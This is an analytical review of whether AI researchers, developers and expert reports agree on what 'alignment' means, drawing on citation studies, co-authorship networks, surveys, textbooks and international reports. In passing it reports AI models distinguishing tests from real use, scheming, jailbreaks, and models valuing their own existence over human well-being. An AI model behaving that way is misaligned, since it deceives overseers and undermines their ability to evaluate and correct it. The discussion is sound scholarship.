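A study that begins with four papers on human feedback and follows their citations will find a lot of research on preferences. A philosopher writing about value alignment, or a computer scientist working with formal norms, may have no reason to cite InstructGPT. McKinlay and colleagues instead looked for papers on getting humans and autonomous systems to behave in ways that people find morally or socially acceptable, a criterion that doesn't depend on any training method. The 82% partly reflects how Smart and colleagues chose their papers, and the 79% is not the share of all alignment papers that leave values undefined.

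The ACL Anthology collection is a partial check, because its papers did not have to cite any particular work. Its two clusters on human feedback and preference data contain 75 papers, or 27% of the total. This is the largest single approach but far from 82%. The two percentages measure different things, since a paper on cultural norms may still use preference data in its experiments. Even 27% may be a little high for the archive's research on social alignment, because three of the seven search keywords, "feedback", "prefer" and the stem of "reinforcement", come from the vocabulary of RLHF.

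The 82% is best read as describing the research that grew out of early work on human feedback. This research is influential because the same methods went into the chatbots that people use, but not everyone who writes about alignment follows the same practices.

Neither study shows whether definitions are becoming more common, because Smart and colleagues pooled nine years of papers and Dönmez and Falenska pooled nearly four. A breakdown by year would test whether agreement is emerging. Dönmez and Falenska have published their corpus and the code that built it, so someone could attempt one.

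### Defining alignment without defining values

A paper can leave values undefined and still define alignment. Christiano's definition of intent alignment, for instance, doesn't mention values. The InstructGPT paper calls a model aligned if it is helpful, honest and harmless, and adds that its procedure fits the model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly labellers and researchers, "rather than any broader notion of 'human values'". This may be a poor definition, but it specifies both a target and whose preferences the model is fitted to, so it would be unfair to group the paper with those that promise alignment with human values and never say what they are.

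This kind of definition is now standard in industry. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) reviewed the public documentation of six families of language models: OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Gemma, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. In all six, the developers' aims amounted to helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness. Only Anthropic and Alibaba claimed to represent human values. The three aims come from a 2021 paper by Askell and others at Anthropic, who chose them partly because they were "simple and memorable". Chalkidis found no later developer that had contested them or changed them much.

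Five competing companies adopted much the same aims, which is close to a shared definition, although they did not all use the same words. Google's first Gemini report lists creativity, factuality and safety among its objectives, and Meta's Llama 2 report lists helpfulness and safety. Chalkidis matches these by analogy to the three aims of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Developers also interpreted the aims differently. OpenAI's researchers doubted that they could measure honesty, since they could not tell what a model believed, so they measured whether its statements were true. Anthropic mostly let its crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant.

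Developers also ranked the aims differently when those aims conflicted. For InstructGPT, OpenAI told labellers to put helpfulness first when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. If a user asked how to open a locked car without the key, labellers might prefer a clear explanation under the training instruction and a cautious refusal under the evaluation instruction, so the answer that counted as better aligned could change within a single project. Meta told the people writing example answers for Llama 2 to put harmlessness above helpfulness whenever a prompt might lead to a problematic response.

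Of the three levels of agreement, these companies have something like a shared core formula, narrower than the academic one, but no shared specification.

### Agreement on a method

The developers of all six model families used comparisons between answers in training. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) reports that most providers still depend heavily on RLHF, though they reveal little about how they use it. Using the same training method does not necessarily mean that developers define alignment the same way.

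But the method does not specify whose preferences to use or what question to ask them. In its standard form, the reward model gives each answer a score, and the predicted chance that a person will prefer one answer to another depends only on the difference between their scores. In its work on harmlessness, Anthropic asked crowdworkers to provoke the model and then choose the *more* harmful of two responses. Developers can learn from these choices as readily as from choices of the more helpful response. If Mark used RLHF and asked users which of two feeds they would rather keep scrolling, he would get his polarising recommender. Asking a sample of the public which feed was better for society would probably give him a different one, with no change to the algorithm. Jan Leike and co-authors presented this flexibility as a strength in 2018, calling their approach "agnostic to the ethical paradigm".

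Researchers can therefore use the same methods and still disagree to almost any extent about what "alignment" means. Shared methods may still affect the meaning over time, because people tend to name things after what they do with them. Chalkidis describes "AI alignment" as a training step that developers add after teaching a language model to follow instructions. Anyone who learns the word this way could call a model aligned because it has been through that step, regardless of what it learned.

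Shared data can have a similar effect. Anthropic published about 160,000 of its comparisons, and several of the papers that Smart and colleagues read use this dataset to train or test models. Meta included it in the training data for Llama 2's reward models. Everyone who uses the dataset in these ways adopts, to some extent, the judgements of a group of crowdworkers in the United States about what is helpful and harmless, so they share a kind of specification that nobody had to argue for. Dönmez and Falenska noticed the same habit in safety research, where authors often took their standards from existing datasets without checking whether those standards suited a different population.

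*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) reports that a review of the major RLHF papers found no figures for inter-annotator agreement in most of their methods sections. If annotators disagree about which answer is better, the reward model learns some average of their opinions, which may not match what any of them meant by "better".

Until about 2024, practice converged on preference comparisons without an agreed definition, at least among the developers of large language models and the researchers who built on their work. Since then, the role of human choices has been shrinking. According to Meta's report on Llama 3, models generated most of Llama 3's training data. Chalkidis notes that the most recent documents from OpenAI and Anthropic don't specify whether or how the companies still use human comparisons.

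Developers have several substitutes for human comparisons, including having another model compare the answers. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains, this replaces the probability that a human would prefer an answer with the probability that an AI judge would, so any bias in the judge can distort what the model learns. Where an answer can be checked, as in mathematics or programming, developers can reward the model for correct answers instead of using preferences. RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* says developers fall back on preferences when a question has no right answer, such as which of two poems is better. Preference data would then be limited to the questions on which people are most likely to disagree.

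Anthropic also trains its models on a written account of what it wants. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) describe the values and behaviour the company intends for its Claude models, and say that the document plays a crucial role in training. Anthropic reported on its Alignment Science Blog in May 2026 that demonstrations of good behaviour were often not enough, but that documents about the constitution and stories about AIs behaving admirably improved alignment, even though they looked nothing like the tests. Training on such a description requires a company to write down the values it has in mind, which it can avoid doing when it collects comparisons. Other people can then compare the written values with their own.

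## What collaboration, citations and opinion surveys show about the research community

Researchers can share a meaning without writing it down, because they learn how a word is used from their colleagues and from what they read. Data on collaborations, citations and researchers' opinions might therefore reveal agreement that the definitions in papers do not. The collaboration data seem at first to suggest division instead. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, examined 6,442 papers on AI safety or AI ethics and reported that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field.

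### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025. They drew up 114 safety keywords, such as "reward hacking" and "scalable oversight", and 102 ethics keywords, such as "algorithmic bias" and "surveillance technology", and found that 11,831 papers matched at least one. A language model then screened the titles and abstracts and rejected papers that were mainly about something else, which left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. To check this filter, two people judged 120 of its decisions and agreed on 111. Roytburg and Miller report a Cohen's kappa of 0.925, but that figure is the raw agreement rate (111 out of 120), which isn't corrected for chance.

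The keywords also determined each paper's field. Papers that matched only safety keywords counted as safety, those that matched only ethics keywords as ethics, and the 609 that matched both as mixed. Authors received labels in the same way, from the combined keywords of their papers. The author network included only the 4,564 people with at least two papers, of whom 27% were safety authors, 22% ethics and 51% mixed.

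*Homophily* is the share of links in a network that join members of the same group. Here, two people are linked if they wrote a paper together. A safety researcher with four co-authors in safety and one in ethics has five links, four of them within her group.

Some links will fall within a group by chance. If researchers chose co-authors without regard to field, the expected homophily would be roughly the sum of the squared group shares. With three groups, that is 0.27² + 0.22² + 0.51², or about 38%. Without the mixed authors, 55% of the rest are in safety and 45% in ethics, which gives about 51%.

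Roytburg and Miller tested more carefully whether chance could explain the homophily. They kept every link in place, randomly shuffled the labels among the authors and measured homophily again, repeating this 1,000 times. Fewer than one in a hundred shuffled networks had homophily as high as the real one.

The paper does not explain how it treated the mixed authors, who make up half the network, but its other figures suggest that it left them out. Of the links involving a safety author, 73.5% joined two safety authors, and of the links involving an ethics author, 68.2% joined two ethics authors. If there were only these two groups, all the remaining links would join safety to ethics. For every 100 of those, there would be 277 links within safety and 214 within ethics, so 491 of 591 links, or 83.1%, would be within a group, which is exactly the reported figure. The better baseline is therefore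 51%, not 38%.

Roytburg and Miller presumably assigned each mixed author to whichever field supplied more of that author's keywords. They can't have reached two groups by dropping the mixed authors, because that would leave no links between the fields and make homophily 100%. If all of a researcher's papers match only safety keywords, each of her coauthors has at least one safety paper and so can't be a pure ethics author.

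This way of labelling people also inflates homophily, because a joint paper's keywords count towards all its authors' labels. Suppose a coin toss decided the field of every paper, and two researchers had each written two papers, one of them together. If another toss settled the label of anyone with one paper in each field, each researcher would have a 75% chance of getting the joint paper's label. Their labels would match 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²), although neither had chosen a co-author by field. Shuffling the authors' labels removes both this effect and any real preference for co-authors in the same field, so the test can't distinguish between the two. A fairer test would shuffle the papers' fields and then recompute the authors' labels.

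A second network avoids the problem by linking papers that share an author and labelling each paper from its own keywords. Its homophily was 71.2%, compared with about 50% expected by chance. This is good evidence that people who write one paper on safety tend to write their next on safety too, but specialists in most subjects do the same. Roytburg and Miller don't compare safety and ethics with another pair of specialities, such as machine translation and computer vision, so it is hard to say whether the divide is unusually deep.

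They also report that the connections between the fields depend on a few people. Of the shortest chains of co-authors between safety researchers and ethics researchers, 88.1% ran through the best-connected 5% of authors. (They write 5% of *papers* in the abstract, but the results concern authors.) Any network in which a few people have very many co-authors will look like this, as the figures for shuffled labels show.

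| Measure | Real labels | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Safety–ethics chains that run through the top 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% |
| Safety–ethics chains that run through the top 5% of authors | 88.1% | 86.4% |
| The same, after removing the 100 best-connected authors | 81.8% | 77.5% |
| Safety–ethics pairs within five links of each other | 16.9% | 21.5% |

The shortfall in cross-field pairs within five links of each other is better evidence of distance between the fields. But only 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers were that close, compared with 23.6% of pairs of safety researchers, so an ethics researcher was slightly more likely to be within five links of a given safety researcher than of a given colleague in ethics.

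### Separate groups and shared definitions

Roytburg and Miller considered studying citations but chose co-authorship because they thought it showed more directly who works together. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) mistakenly describes their paper as an investigation of "citation patterns", and uses it to argue that conferences should have separate pools of reviewers for different kinds of alignment research. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a study of which harms safety and ethics researchers examine, correctly describes Roytburg and Miller's paper as a study of co-authorship. The mistake matters because two groups that never write papers together may still often read and cite each other. Roytburg and Miller say they measured social and institutional separation, "not necessarily a complete lack of intellectual cross-pollination".

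Research groups that rarely collaborate can still share a definition. Organic and inorganic chemists may seldom write papers together, but they mean the same thing by a mole. Conversely, two researchers who define alignment differently can write a good paper on jailbreaks together.

Roytburg and Miller believe that the two fields understand alignment differently. In their account, safety researchers treat it as a problem of control, while ethics researchers treat it as a problem of justice and ask whose values and interests a system's objective represents. Safety researchers would ask whether Mark's recommender pursued the objective he intended, and ethics researchers would ask why his objective should be the one that counts. This may well be right, but it comes from their reading of the literature rather than from their network, which contains no definitions and can include papers that never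 mention alignment. Jha and colleagues make the related point that the existence of insular communities can't show whether the ideals that motivate them conflict.

Researchers within a field probably don't all mean the same thing by alignment, either. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviewed 383 mostly peer-reviewed papers on AI safety, found by searching for words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align". It grouped terms that appeared together in titles and abstracts into four clusters. The largest concerned people and society, and included trust and accountability, which Roytburg and Miller treat as a concern of ethics. The most frequent risk in the papers was noisy or unusual data. Someone who makes an image classifier robust to bad data and someone who worries about human extinction may both work on "AI safety", but they have no obvious reason to define alignment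 the same way.

Parts of the safety field are more close-knit. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) summarises a 2024 ethnography in which Ahmed and others studied the safety community associated with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. They found tight networks, shared jargon and a heavy reliance on trust and reputation. A definition could spread quickly in such a group, though people can share jargon and still understand it slightly differently.

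Co-authorship data also miss some of the contact between the fields. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) credits Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh with identifying four common ways in which safety and ethics researchers deal with each other: radical confrontation, disengagement, compartmentalised coexistence and critical bridging. Researchers who openly confront the other field may know its definition very well from criticising it, but they are unlikely to co-author papers with its members.

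Roytburg and Miller pooled six years of papers when they measured homophily, so they can't say whether the fields are growing closer. *Whose Safety?* did find a shift in their relative size, with AI safety growing from 0.5% to 6.4% of accepted papers over six years and overtaking ethics. If the two fields do use "alignment" differently, this growth could make one usage dominant without anyone changing their mind. Suppose 40 safety researchers and 60 ethics researchers each keep to their own field's definition. If 100 more people join the safety group and adopt its definition, the share using it rises from 40% to 70%. A survey of usage would show convergence even though the original 100 researchers disagreed as much as before.

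### What a citation proves

Authors often cite someone when they say what alignment is. They can choose from works including Gabriel's 2020 paper, Christiano's 2018 account of intent alignment, the 2018 paper by Leike and others, Russell's 2019 book and the survey by Ji and colleagues. Even if one of these attracted far more citations than the rest, that would not necessarily mean that most researchers had accepted its definition.

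A citation count shows only how many later works mention a source, not why they mention it. Smart and colleagues began their collection with four papers that each had more than 1,000 citations on Google Scholar, but anyone who trains models on human preferences has a reason to cite those papers, whatever their own definition of alignment. Smart and colleagues treat citation counts as only a weak proxy for a paper's quality and impact.

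Authors cite Gabriel's paper both for a common definition of alignment and for the lack of one. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* opens with the core formula and cites Gabriel for it, then cites him for the point that alignment can have different targets, and again when arguing that alignment is not well defined.

Smart and colleagues also cite him in both ways. They first cite him, with several others, for the belief that aligning AI with human values could avert catastrophe. Later they cite him when they say that researchers leave moral values undefined or underspecified.

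Both uses are fair to Gabriel. In a summary for DeepMind's website, he starts with the formula that value alignment is about ensuring that AI systems are "properly aligned with human values". He then divides the question into a technical part, how to encode values in a machine, and a normative part, which values to encode. In the paper's abstract, he stresses the "significant differences" between his six targets. He uses the formula to introduce the problem and then argues that it leaves the most important choices open. An author who cites him may therefore accept the formula and deny that there is any shared specification, and a citation count can't distinguish between these two uses.

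He is probably not the only author whose work is cited this way. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* cites a single work for both the common description of value alignment and an attempt to refine it.

People also cite the survey by Ji and colleagues without using its definition. Smart and colleagues cite it for its four principles and for training with AI feedback. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* cites it for the distinction between "forward alignment" (training systems to be aligned) and "backward alignment" (evaluating and governing them afterwards). An author can use any of these ideas without accepting the survey's definition of alignment.

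Authors sometimes cite a work for a definition that differs from the one it contains. The 2018 paper by Leike and others concerned the *user's* intentions, but Ji and colleagues, and later *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, cite it for a definition that refers to human intentions or values. A researcher who counted these citations as support for Leike's definition would be including authors who, perhaps without noticing, gave a different one.

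To learn about definitions from citations, someone would have to read the sentence around each citation. Annotators could record whether the author adopts the cited definition, rejects it, mentions it as one of several, or cites the work for something else. They would need to label each mention separately, since a single paper may cite Gabriel in two or three of these ways. A rising share of authors adopting one definition would be much better evidence of an emerging consensus than a growing number of citations, which any popular work in an expanding field will receive.

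### A survey of 2,778 AI researchers

Opinion surveys collect researchers' views directly, but they can measure support for working on a problem without measuring what researchers call it. In the autumn of 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed people who had published in six leading AI venues during the previous year. Of those contacted, 2,778 (15%) took part (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024).

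One set of questions, on what Grace and colleagues call the alignment problem, began by summarizing Stuart Russell's argument that with advanced AI "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". A majority of respondents thought the argument pointed to a problem that was either very important (41%) or among the most important in the field (13%). A majority also thought the problem was harder or much harder than other problems in AI, but respondents did not generally consider it more valuable to work on today.

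These answers show what researchers thought of Russell's problem after reading a description of it. They don't show what those researchers mean by "alignment". A respondent could agree that Russell's problem is very important and still use "alignment" to mean making a chatbot respect local customs. Russell's wording describes Ted's trouble quite well, since he asked for a program that ignored race and got one that used names and addresses instead. It fits Mark's case less well, because he got both what he asked for and what he wanted. Someone who thinks Russell's problem is among the most important in AI may or may not think that Mark's recommender is misaligned.

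Grace and colleagues did vary their definition of "AI safety research". Both versions gave examples that included work on interpretability and long-term existential risks, and one added an example about detecting and reducing bias in AI models. The two groups of respondents gave almost the same answers when asked how much society should prioritise such research, and 70% of all respondents wanted it to have a higher priority. Perhaps they already counted work on bias as safety research, in which case the boundary between safety and ethics matters less to AI researchers in general than to people within those fields. But they may also have reacted to the word "safety" and paid little attention to the examples, or supported both kinds of work while still regarding them as different. The question was about priorities, so the answers fit any of these explanations.

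Elsewhere in the survey, a change in wording moved the forecast by about 70 years. When Grace and colleagues asked when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. When they asked about every *occupation* instead, the date was 2116. The two questions are very similar, and Grace and colleagues say they do not know why the answers differ so much. It would therefore be risky to give respondents one definition of alignment and treat their answers as opinions about alignment in general.

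A survey could describe particular cases instead of supplying a definition. It might ask researchers whether Mark's recommender and Ted's hiring program are aligned, and why. If nearly all of them called Ted's program misaligned but they disagreed about Mark's recommender, that would suggest that they share a core formula but not a specification. Grace and colleagues' survey, the third in a series that began in 2016, repeated many earlier questions so that answers could be compared across years. Repeating the two cases in the same way would show whether researchers were coming to agree about Mark's recommender.

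## How textbooks, courses and expert reports define alignment

Textbooks and courses for newcomers have to define alignment, even if researchers disagree about it, and reports for governments usually include a glossary. Such works tend to record existing agreement, so they are a sensible place to look for a consensus. Seven of them loosely define alignment as AI doing what people intend or value. But they apply this definition to different things, and only one, the page for an online course, names a single party whose intentions count.

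### Seven definitions side by side

*Foundations of Large Language Models* (Xiao and Zhu, 2026) is a textbook on how language models work, and its October 2026 edition has a chapter on alignment. BlueDot Impact, which teaches AI safety courses, explains the term on a page for its students. *What is AI Alignment?* is a one-paragraph entry in an online glossary from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI). *Securing the Future of GenAI* (Christodorescu, Craven and colleagues, 2024) reports on a workshop at Google where policy and technology experts discussed how to regulate generative AI.

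The other three documents come from large international groups. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) and its second edition, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), give governments a review of the evidence on the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI. The *Singapore Consensus* (2025) sets out research priorities that more than 100 participants from 11 countries discussed at a conference in April 2025.

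| Document | Object of alignment | Target | Whose | Does it admit disagreement? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiao and Zhu | A language model's outputs | Expectations | "Human", in practice mostly users' | Only that the word's meaning varies by field and over time |
| BlueDot Impact | What the system is trying to do | Intentions | Its creators' | Yes, with ten other definitions |
| Stanford HAI | Goals and behaviour | Values, rules and intentions | People's in general | No |
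| Christodorescu and colleagues | How the model performs | Values and intent | Humans' in general | Yes, but with "common themes" |
| *International AI Safety Report* | How an AI tends to use its capabilities | Intentions or values | Depends on the context | Not openly |
| Bengio and colleagues | How an AI tends to use its capabilities | Intentions, values or norms | Depends on the context | Not openly |
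| *Singapore Consensus*, glossary | Behaviour, goals and values, with the emphasis on behaviour | Whatever somebody intends | Not stated | Yes |

Every row mentions intention or something close to it. Most also mention values, but they differ on whose values they mean. The Singapore glossary refers to the AI's values, which should be the ones somebody intended it to have. Both editions of the safety report refer to people's values, which the AI should act in line with. Suppose a bank intends its chatbot to value sales above its customers' savings, and trains it successfully. The chatbot is aligned by the Singapore glossary's definition, but a critic could call it misaligned by the definition in either edition of the safety report.

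### Outputs, tendencies and a stage of training

Xiao and Zhu open their chapter by explaining that alignment in language processing used to mean linking the corresponding parts of two texts, such as the words of a Chinese sentence and its English translation. Researchers now use the word more broadly for "the process of aligning model outputs with human expectations".

Much of what this covers has nothing to do with danger. In one of their examples, a model receives an article about daylight saving time and a request to summarise it in three sentences. A model that has only learned to predict the next word would probably carry on writing the article. Developers correct this with supervised fine-tuning, in which they train the model further on pairs of an instruction x and a desired answer y. They adjust the model's parameters, θ, to make this sum as large as possible:

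Σ log Pr_θ(y | x)

Here Pr_θ(y | x) is the probability the model assigns to the desired answer y given the instruction x, and the sum runs over all the pairs. Xiao and Zhu's sample pairs include translating a sentence into French, picking the revenue out of an earnings report and deciding whether an email is spam. They call this "instruction alignment". The formula has no term for how much an answer matters, so learning to recognise spam and learning to refuse to help someone commit a poisoning improve alignment in the same way.

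Xiao and Zhu use human comparisons between answers to capture expectations that people find hard to put into words, such as what is culturally appropriate, and call this "human preference alignment". They also count prompting as a kind of alignment that needs no training. In this sense, a user who gets a better summary by rewording the request has aligned the model a little.

People who use "alignment" to name a stage in building a language model don't all agree on where that stage starts. Xiao and Zhu's textbook divides development into pre-training and alignment, and includes in alignment the training that teaches a model to follow instructions. Chalkidis's review of industry documents places alignment after that training.

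Both editions of the safety report define alignment as a propensity, or tendency, separate from what an AI can do. A chatbot might be able to write a convincing scam but have no tendency to write one. Checking only outputs can miss a tendency. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish between tests and real use, which could let a model behave well only during tests.

Like Christiano, BlueDot Impact defines alignment by what a system is trying to do, but it refers to the system's creators where he refers to its "operator". This definition separates misalignment from incompetence. A medical system that gives dangerous advice while trying to give accurate advice is incompetent. A medical classifier that has learned to look for rulers in its images, instead of signs of disease, is misaligned. BlueDot Impact concedes that the two are often hard to tell apart, especially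 in language models, because a different prompt can bring out a much better answer. An observer may not know whether the first answer was worse because the model was unable to do the task or because it was doing something else.

These choices affect how sources classify failures such as jailbreaks, in which a user tricks a model into giving harmful answers. BlueDot Impact counts jailbreaks as an alignment problem, because creators intend their models to follow their instructions, but also as a problem of governance and of society's resilience. Christodorescu and colleagues treat them as attacks on alignment. The *Singapore Consensus* discusses them under robustness, which means continuing to behave as intended in unfamiliar or hostile conditions. A jailbroken model meets some of Xiao and Zhu's requirements, because it produces the output its user wants, but not their requirement that outputs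 be ethically sound.

It is also somewhat unclear where an AI system ends. The Singapore glossary defines alignment as creating or modifying an AI, and control as monitoring it afterwards and intervening where necessary, but notes that the two can overlap. A filter that blocks questions about bioweapons may be part of the system or a safeguard outside it, depending on where one draws the boundary. A developer could therefore reclassify the same filter from control to alignment without changing the software.

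### Who chooses the goals

One of BlueDot Impact's examples closely resembles Mark's recommender. Social media companies want advertising profits, so they build systems that maximise engagement, and the systems promote clickbait, misinformation and extremist content. BlueDot Impact classes this as misalignment because the companies wanted profits and lose some when advertisers leave, not because the content harms readers. If the advertisers had stayed, the same systems would have been doing what their creators wanted. Mark's recommender did what he wanted, because it got him the engagement he was after.

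BlueDot Impact accepts that such cases can be harmful, but it treats alignment as only one of several problems in making AI go well. Alignment provides the means of steering AI, moral philosophy has to determine which intentions would be good, governance has to deter harmful uses, and resilience means preparing society for the damage. A student who learned the word from this course would probably describe Mark's case as a failure of ethics or governance.

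Gabriel, whose classification of targets many of these authors know, treats the choice of values as the normative part of the alignment problem, so a team that built a perfectly obedient machine would have left part of the problem unsolved. He and BlueDot Impact may well agree about what has to happen before AI benefits society, but they disagree about how much of it to call alignment. This difference is about words, but it affects what a reader should conclude from a claim that somebody has solved alignment.

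Christodorescu and colleagues define alignment still more broadly. They write that perfectly aligned models are "by definition safe and secure", because developers have made them pursue the intended objectives in ways that satisfy human expectations. This definition rules out a system that is aligned but harmful, whereas BlueDot Impact considers such a system possible and therefore adds governance and moral philosophy to the list.

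Christodorescu and colleagues reached this view after quoting Wikipedia's definition and a statement by OpenAI, and finding "human values" and "human intent" in both. The Wikipedia passage refers to people's intended goals, preferences or ethical principles, but not to values. It then calls a system aligned if it "advances its intended objectives", which Mark's recommender does. The two sources do share a theme, but they had to treat ethical principles and values as the same thing to find it.

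A definition of alignment that mentions only human values or human intent doesn't specify whose should prevail when people disagree. China's rules for generative AI, for example, aim to prevent content that fails to uphold core party values, and Christodorescu and colleagues call the content that the government fears "potentially unaligned". A chatbot that declined to discuss a banned subject would be aligned with those values but not with the intentions of a user who wanted an answer.

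Stanford HAI avoids the problem by treating values, rules and intentions as one thing, "what people actually want". It adds that a system should do the right thing in new situations and not follow instructions literally in ways that cause harm. Ted's hiring program plainly fails this definition, since it did not do what he wanted. But people sometimes intend to break rules, and some rules conflict with their values, and Stanford HAI doesn't say which should take priority. The omission may be excusable in a single paragraph, but this is the only one of the seven documents that doesn't acknowledge that "alignment" could mean different things.

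BlueDot Impact lists ten definitions by other people and organisations, some of which disagree with its own. Four of them mention human values: those of the researcher Richard Ngo, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and IBM. Two, by Jan Leike and Paul Christiano, refer to what someone intends or wants, without mentioning values. The remaining four do neither in so many words:

- Nate Soares defines alignment as the problem of how, in principle, to direct a powerful AI towards a specific goal.
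- Holden Karnofsky asks for very powerful systems that don't aim to bring down civilisation.
- Ryan Greenblatt, in a particular context, asks only that models aren't scheming, which roughly means pretending to cooperate while pursuing other goals.
- Anthropic refers to building safe, reliable and steerable systems as AI approaches the intelligence of its designers.

Mark's recommender easily passes Karnofsky's and Greenblatt's tests, because it does not aim to harm civilisation and hides nothing from him. It would have difficulty meeting IBM's aim of encoding human values and goals, if that were applied to recommenders. Three of the four definitions from companies mention values, compared with one of the six from individual researchers. This difference may be chance, because the sample is tiny and BlueDot Impact chose it to illustrate variety. The wording BlueDot Impact attributes to Google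 DeepMind also matches the formula that Gabriel used only to introduce the problem.

Researchers in AI safety therefore don't agree on what alignment means, even when they care about the same dangers. Leike's definition requires a system to do the intended task as well as it could, while Christiano's requires only that it try to do what its operator wants. An assistant that tries to help but makes mistakes it could have avoided is aligned by Christiano's definition and misaligned by Leike's.

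There is some sign that definitions follow the habits of each field. Xiao and Zhu, who write for students of language processing, begin with outputs. BlueDot Impact, which teaches safety, begins with what a system is trying to do. Gabriel, a philosopher, gives much of his attention to the choice of values. But one textbook can't show that machine-learning textbooks agree on a definition. In their first few pages on alignment, Xiao and Zhu refer to users' instructions, intents and preferences, as well as human values and social norms. Reviewers found that research papers mix targets in the same way.

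BlueDot Impact suggests that consensus is lacking because the field is new and unusually broad, and because AI researchers have an incentive to present their work as good for society. If the incentive matters, more discussion of definitions might not produce agreement, because people would keep extending whatever term the field adopted to new kinds of work as long as it sounded good.

### What the expert groups agreed to

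An international report may be better evidence of agreement than a textbook, since many people had a chance to object to its wording. For the *Singapore Consensus*, a planning committee of eight prepared a consultation draft, sent it to all the participants and revised it over several rounds of comments. The committee included Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio, and the contributors included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several government AI safety institutes. They aimed to collect points of broad consensus.

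They did not claim consensus on definitions. They call their approach to terminology "humble" and make "no claims whatsoever" that their definitions are better than the alternatives. In a note under the glossary, they explain that the entries specify only how the document uses each term, not how anyone should use it in general, so the entry on alignment is a working definition. They also write that they use "AGI" (artificial general intelligence), "ASI" (artificial superintelligence) and "intelligence" much as the people who first defined those terms did, but they don't mention an original definition of alignment.

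The authors also don't keep to their own glossary definition, in which a developer aligns an AI by making it meet intended behaviour, goals and values. In a passage on "ethical and legal alignment", they ask how to ensure that the specification itself, meaning the statement of what the system should do, respects law and ethics. They also write about the difficulty of aligning a system with "a single human's values", where the values again belong to the person.

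The document does have separate terms for the choice of goals, borrowed from engineering. *Verification* means checking whether a system meets its specification, and *validation* means checking whether the specification and the finished system meet the needs of the user, the developer or society. Mark's recommender would pass verification if his specification was to maximise engagement. Whether it passed validation would depend on whose needs the examiner considered. If the developer's needs were enough, it would only have to meet Mark's. The distinction helps to show that the disagreement is about whose needs count, but doesn't settle it.

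The agreement that the participants recorded includes a statement that others disagree and that the definitions are not all compatible. Participants could have objected to this substantive claim, so it is better evidence of their opinions than the glossary entry, which they could accept for one document without believing it was correct. It is still much weaker evidence than a vote, because a person who came to discuss bioweapons might not have read the paragraph closely.

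Bengio and colleagues, a team of more than 30 writers, worked under different rules that gave them full discretion over the content. Experts nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations, including China, India and the European Union, gave technical feedback, as did reviewers from companies and civil society. The writers incorporated this feedback where they thought it appropriate. The report carries a disclaimer that it doesn't necessarily represent the views of its chair, any individual writer or adviser, or any government that supported it. The countries that nominated experts therefore can't be said to have adopted its definition of alignment.

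The entry was also easy to accept. Its first sentence gives a version of the core formula, and its second adds that, depending on the context, the intentions and values may be those of developers, users, specific communities or society as a whole. People who think alignment concerns the developer's intentions and people who think it concerns society's values can both accept this, because they can agree on the concept while keeping different conceptions of it.

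The same system can therefore be both aligned and misaligned. Bengio and colleagues define misalignment as a propensity to use capabilities in ways that conflict with human intentions, values *or* norms. Mark's recommender meets the definition of alignment because it is in line with a developer's intentions, but it also meets the definition of misalignment because it conflicts with the values of a society that dislikes polarisation. The phrase "depending on the context" presumably means that readers should choose one party before they judge. But two officials who chose different parties could both cite the glossary correctly and reach opposite conclusions.

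The writers end their entry on open source models by noting that people still disagree about which components a developer must release and whether some restrictions on use are acceptable, but they note no disagreement in their entry on alignment. Perhaps they thought that people who apply the word "alignment" to different parties are only using it in different contexts, whereas people who argue about "open source" are arguing about the same thing. The Singapore authors evidently saw it differently, since they call some definitions of alignment incompatible.

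The Singapore document builds on the 2025 *International AI Safety Report* and repeats its definition of an AI agent almost word for word, but it defines alignment differently. The report defines alignment as a tendency that an AI has, whereas the Singapore glossary defines it as something that people do to an AI and does not include human values among the targets.

The two groups also had members in common. Bengio chaired the safety report and sat on the Singapore committee, and Sören Mindermann, one of the Singapore writing coordinators, also worked on the safety report. The Singapore writers therefore knew of the safety report's definition, and they respected the report enough to copy from it, but they still preferred another definition for their purposes. They may have had a modest reason, such as wanting a term that fitted an engineering framework of specification and verification. Even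 so, one would expect people to treat a working definition this way, but not a standard one.

### What changed between editions

An emerging consensus might appear as a gradual change in wording between editions, and both projects have produced a second edition. Participants from 13 countries met in Singapore in May 2026 to update the research agenda. The new edition keeps the entry on alignment, the note about general use and the paragraph on incompatible definitions unchanged. The introduction no longer includes the remark about a humble approach, but the note makes the same point, so the remark was probably cut just to shorten the text.

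One deletion does affect the argument for the working definition, "ensuring that AI behaves as intended". That argument rests on how little scientists know about the goals or values of today's systems. But the 2025 *Singapore Consensus* also cited research that had found consistent and sometimes harmful value systems in AI models, including models that placed more value on their own existence than on human well-being, which was hard to reconcile with the argument. The 2026 edition leaves out that research and keeps the focus on behaviour.

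It also gives a heading to "pluralistic and legal alignment", which concerns how to build systems for people who disagree. Both editions call such disagreement a fundamentally unsolvable problem but recommend accepted ways of managing it, such as voting. The new edition also warns against "pluralism washing", in which technical methods for balancing opinions distract from deeper problems of bias and power. The definition of alignment, however, hasn't changed to include this subject.

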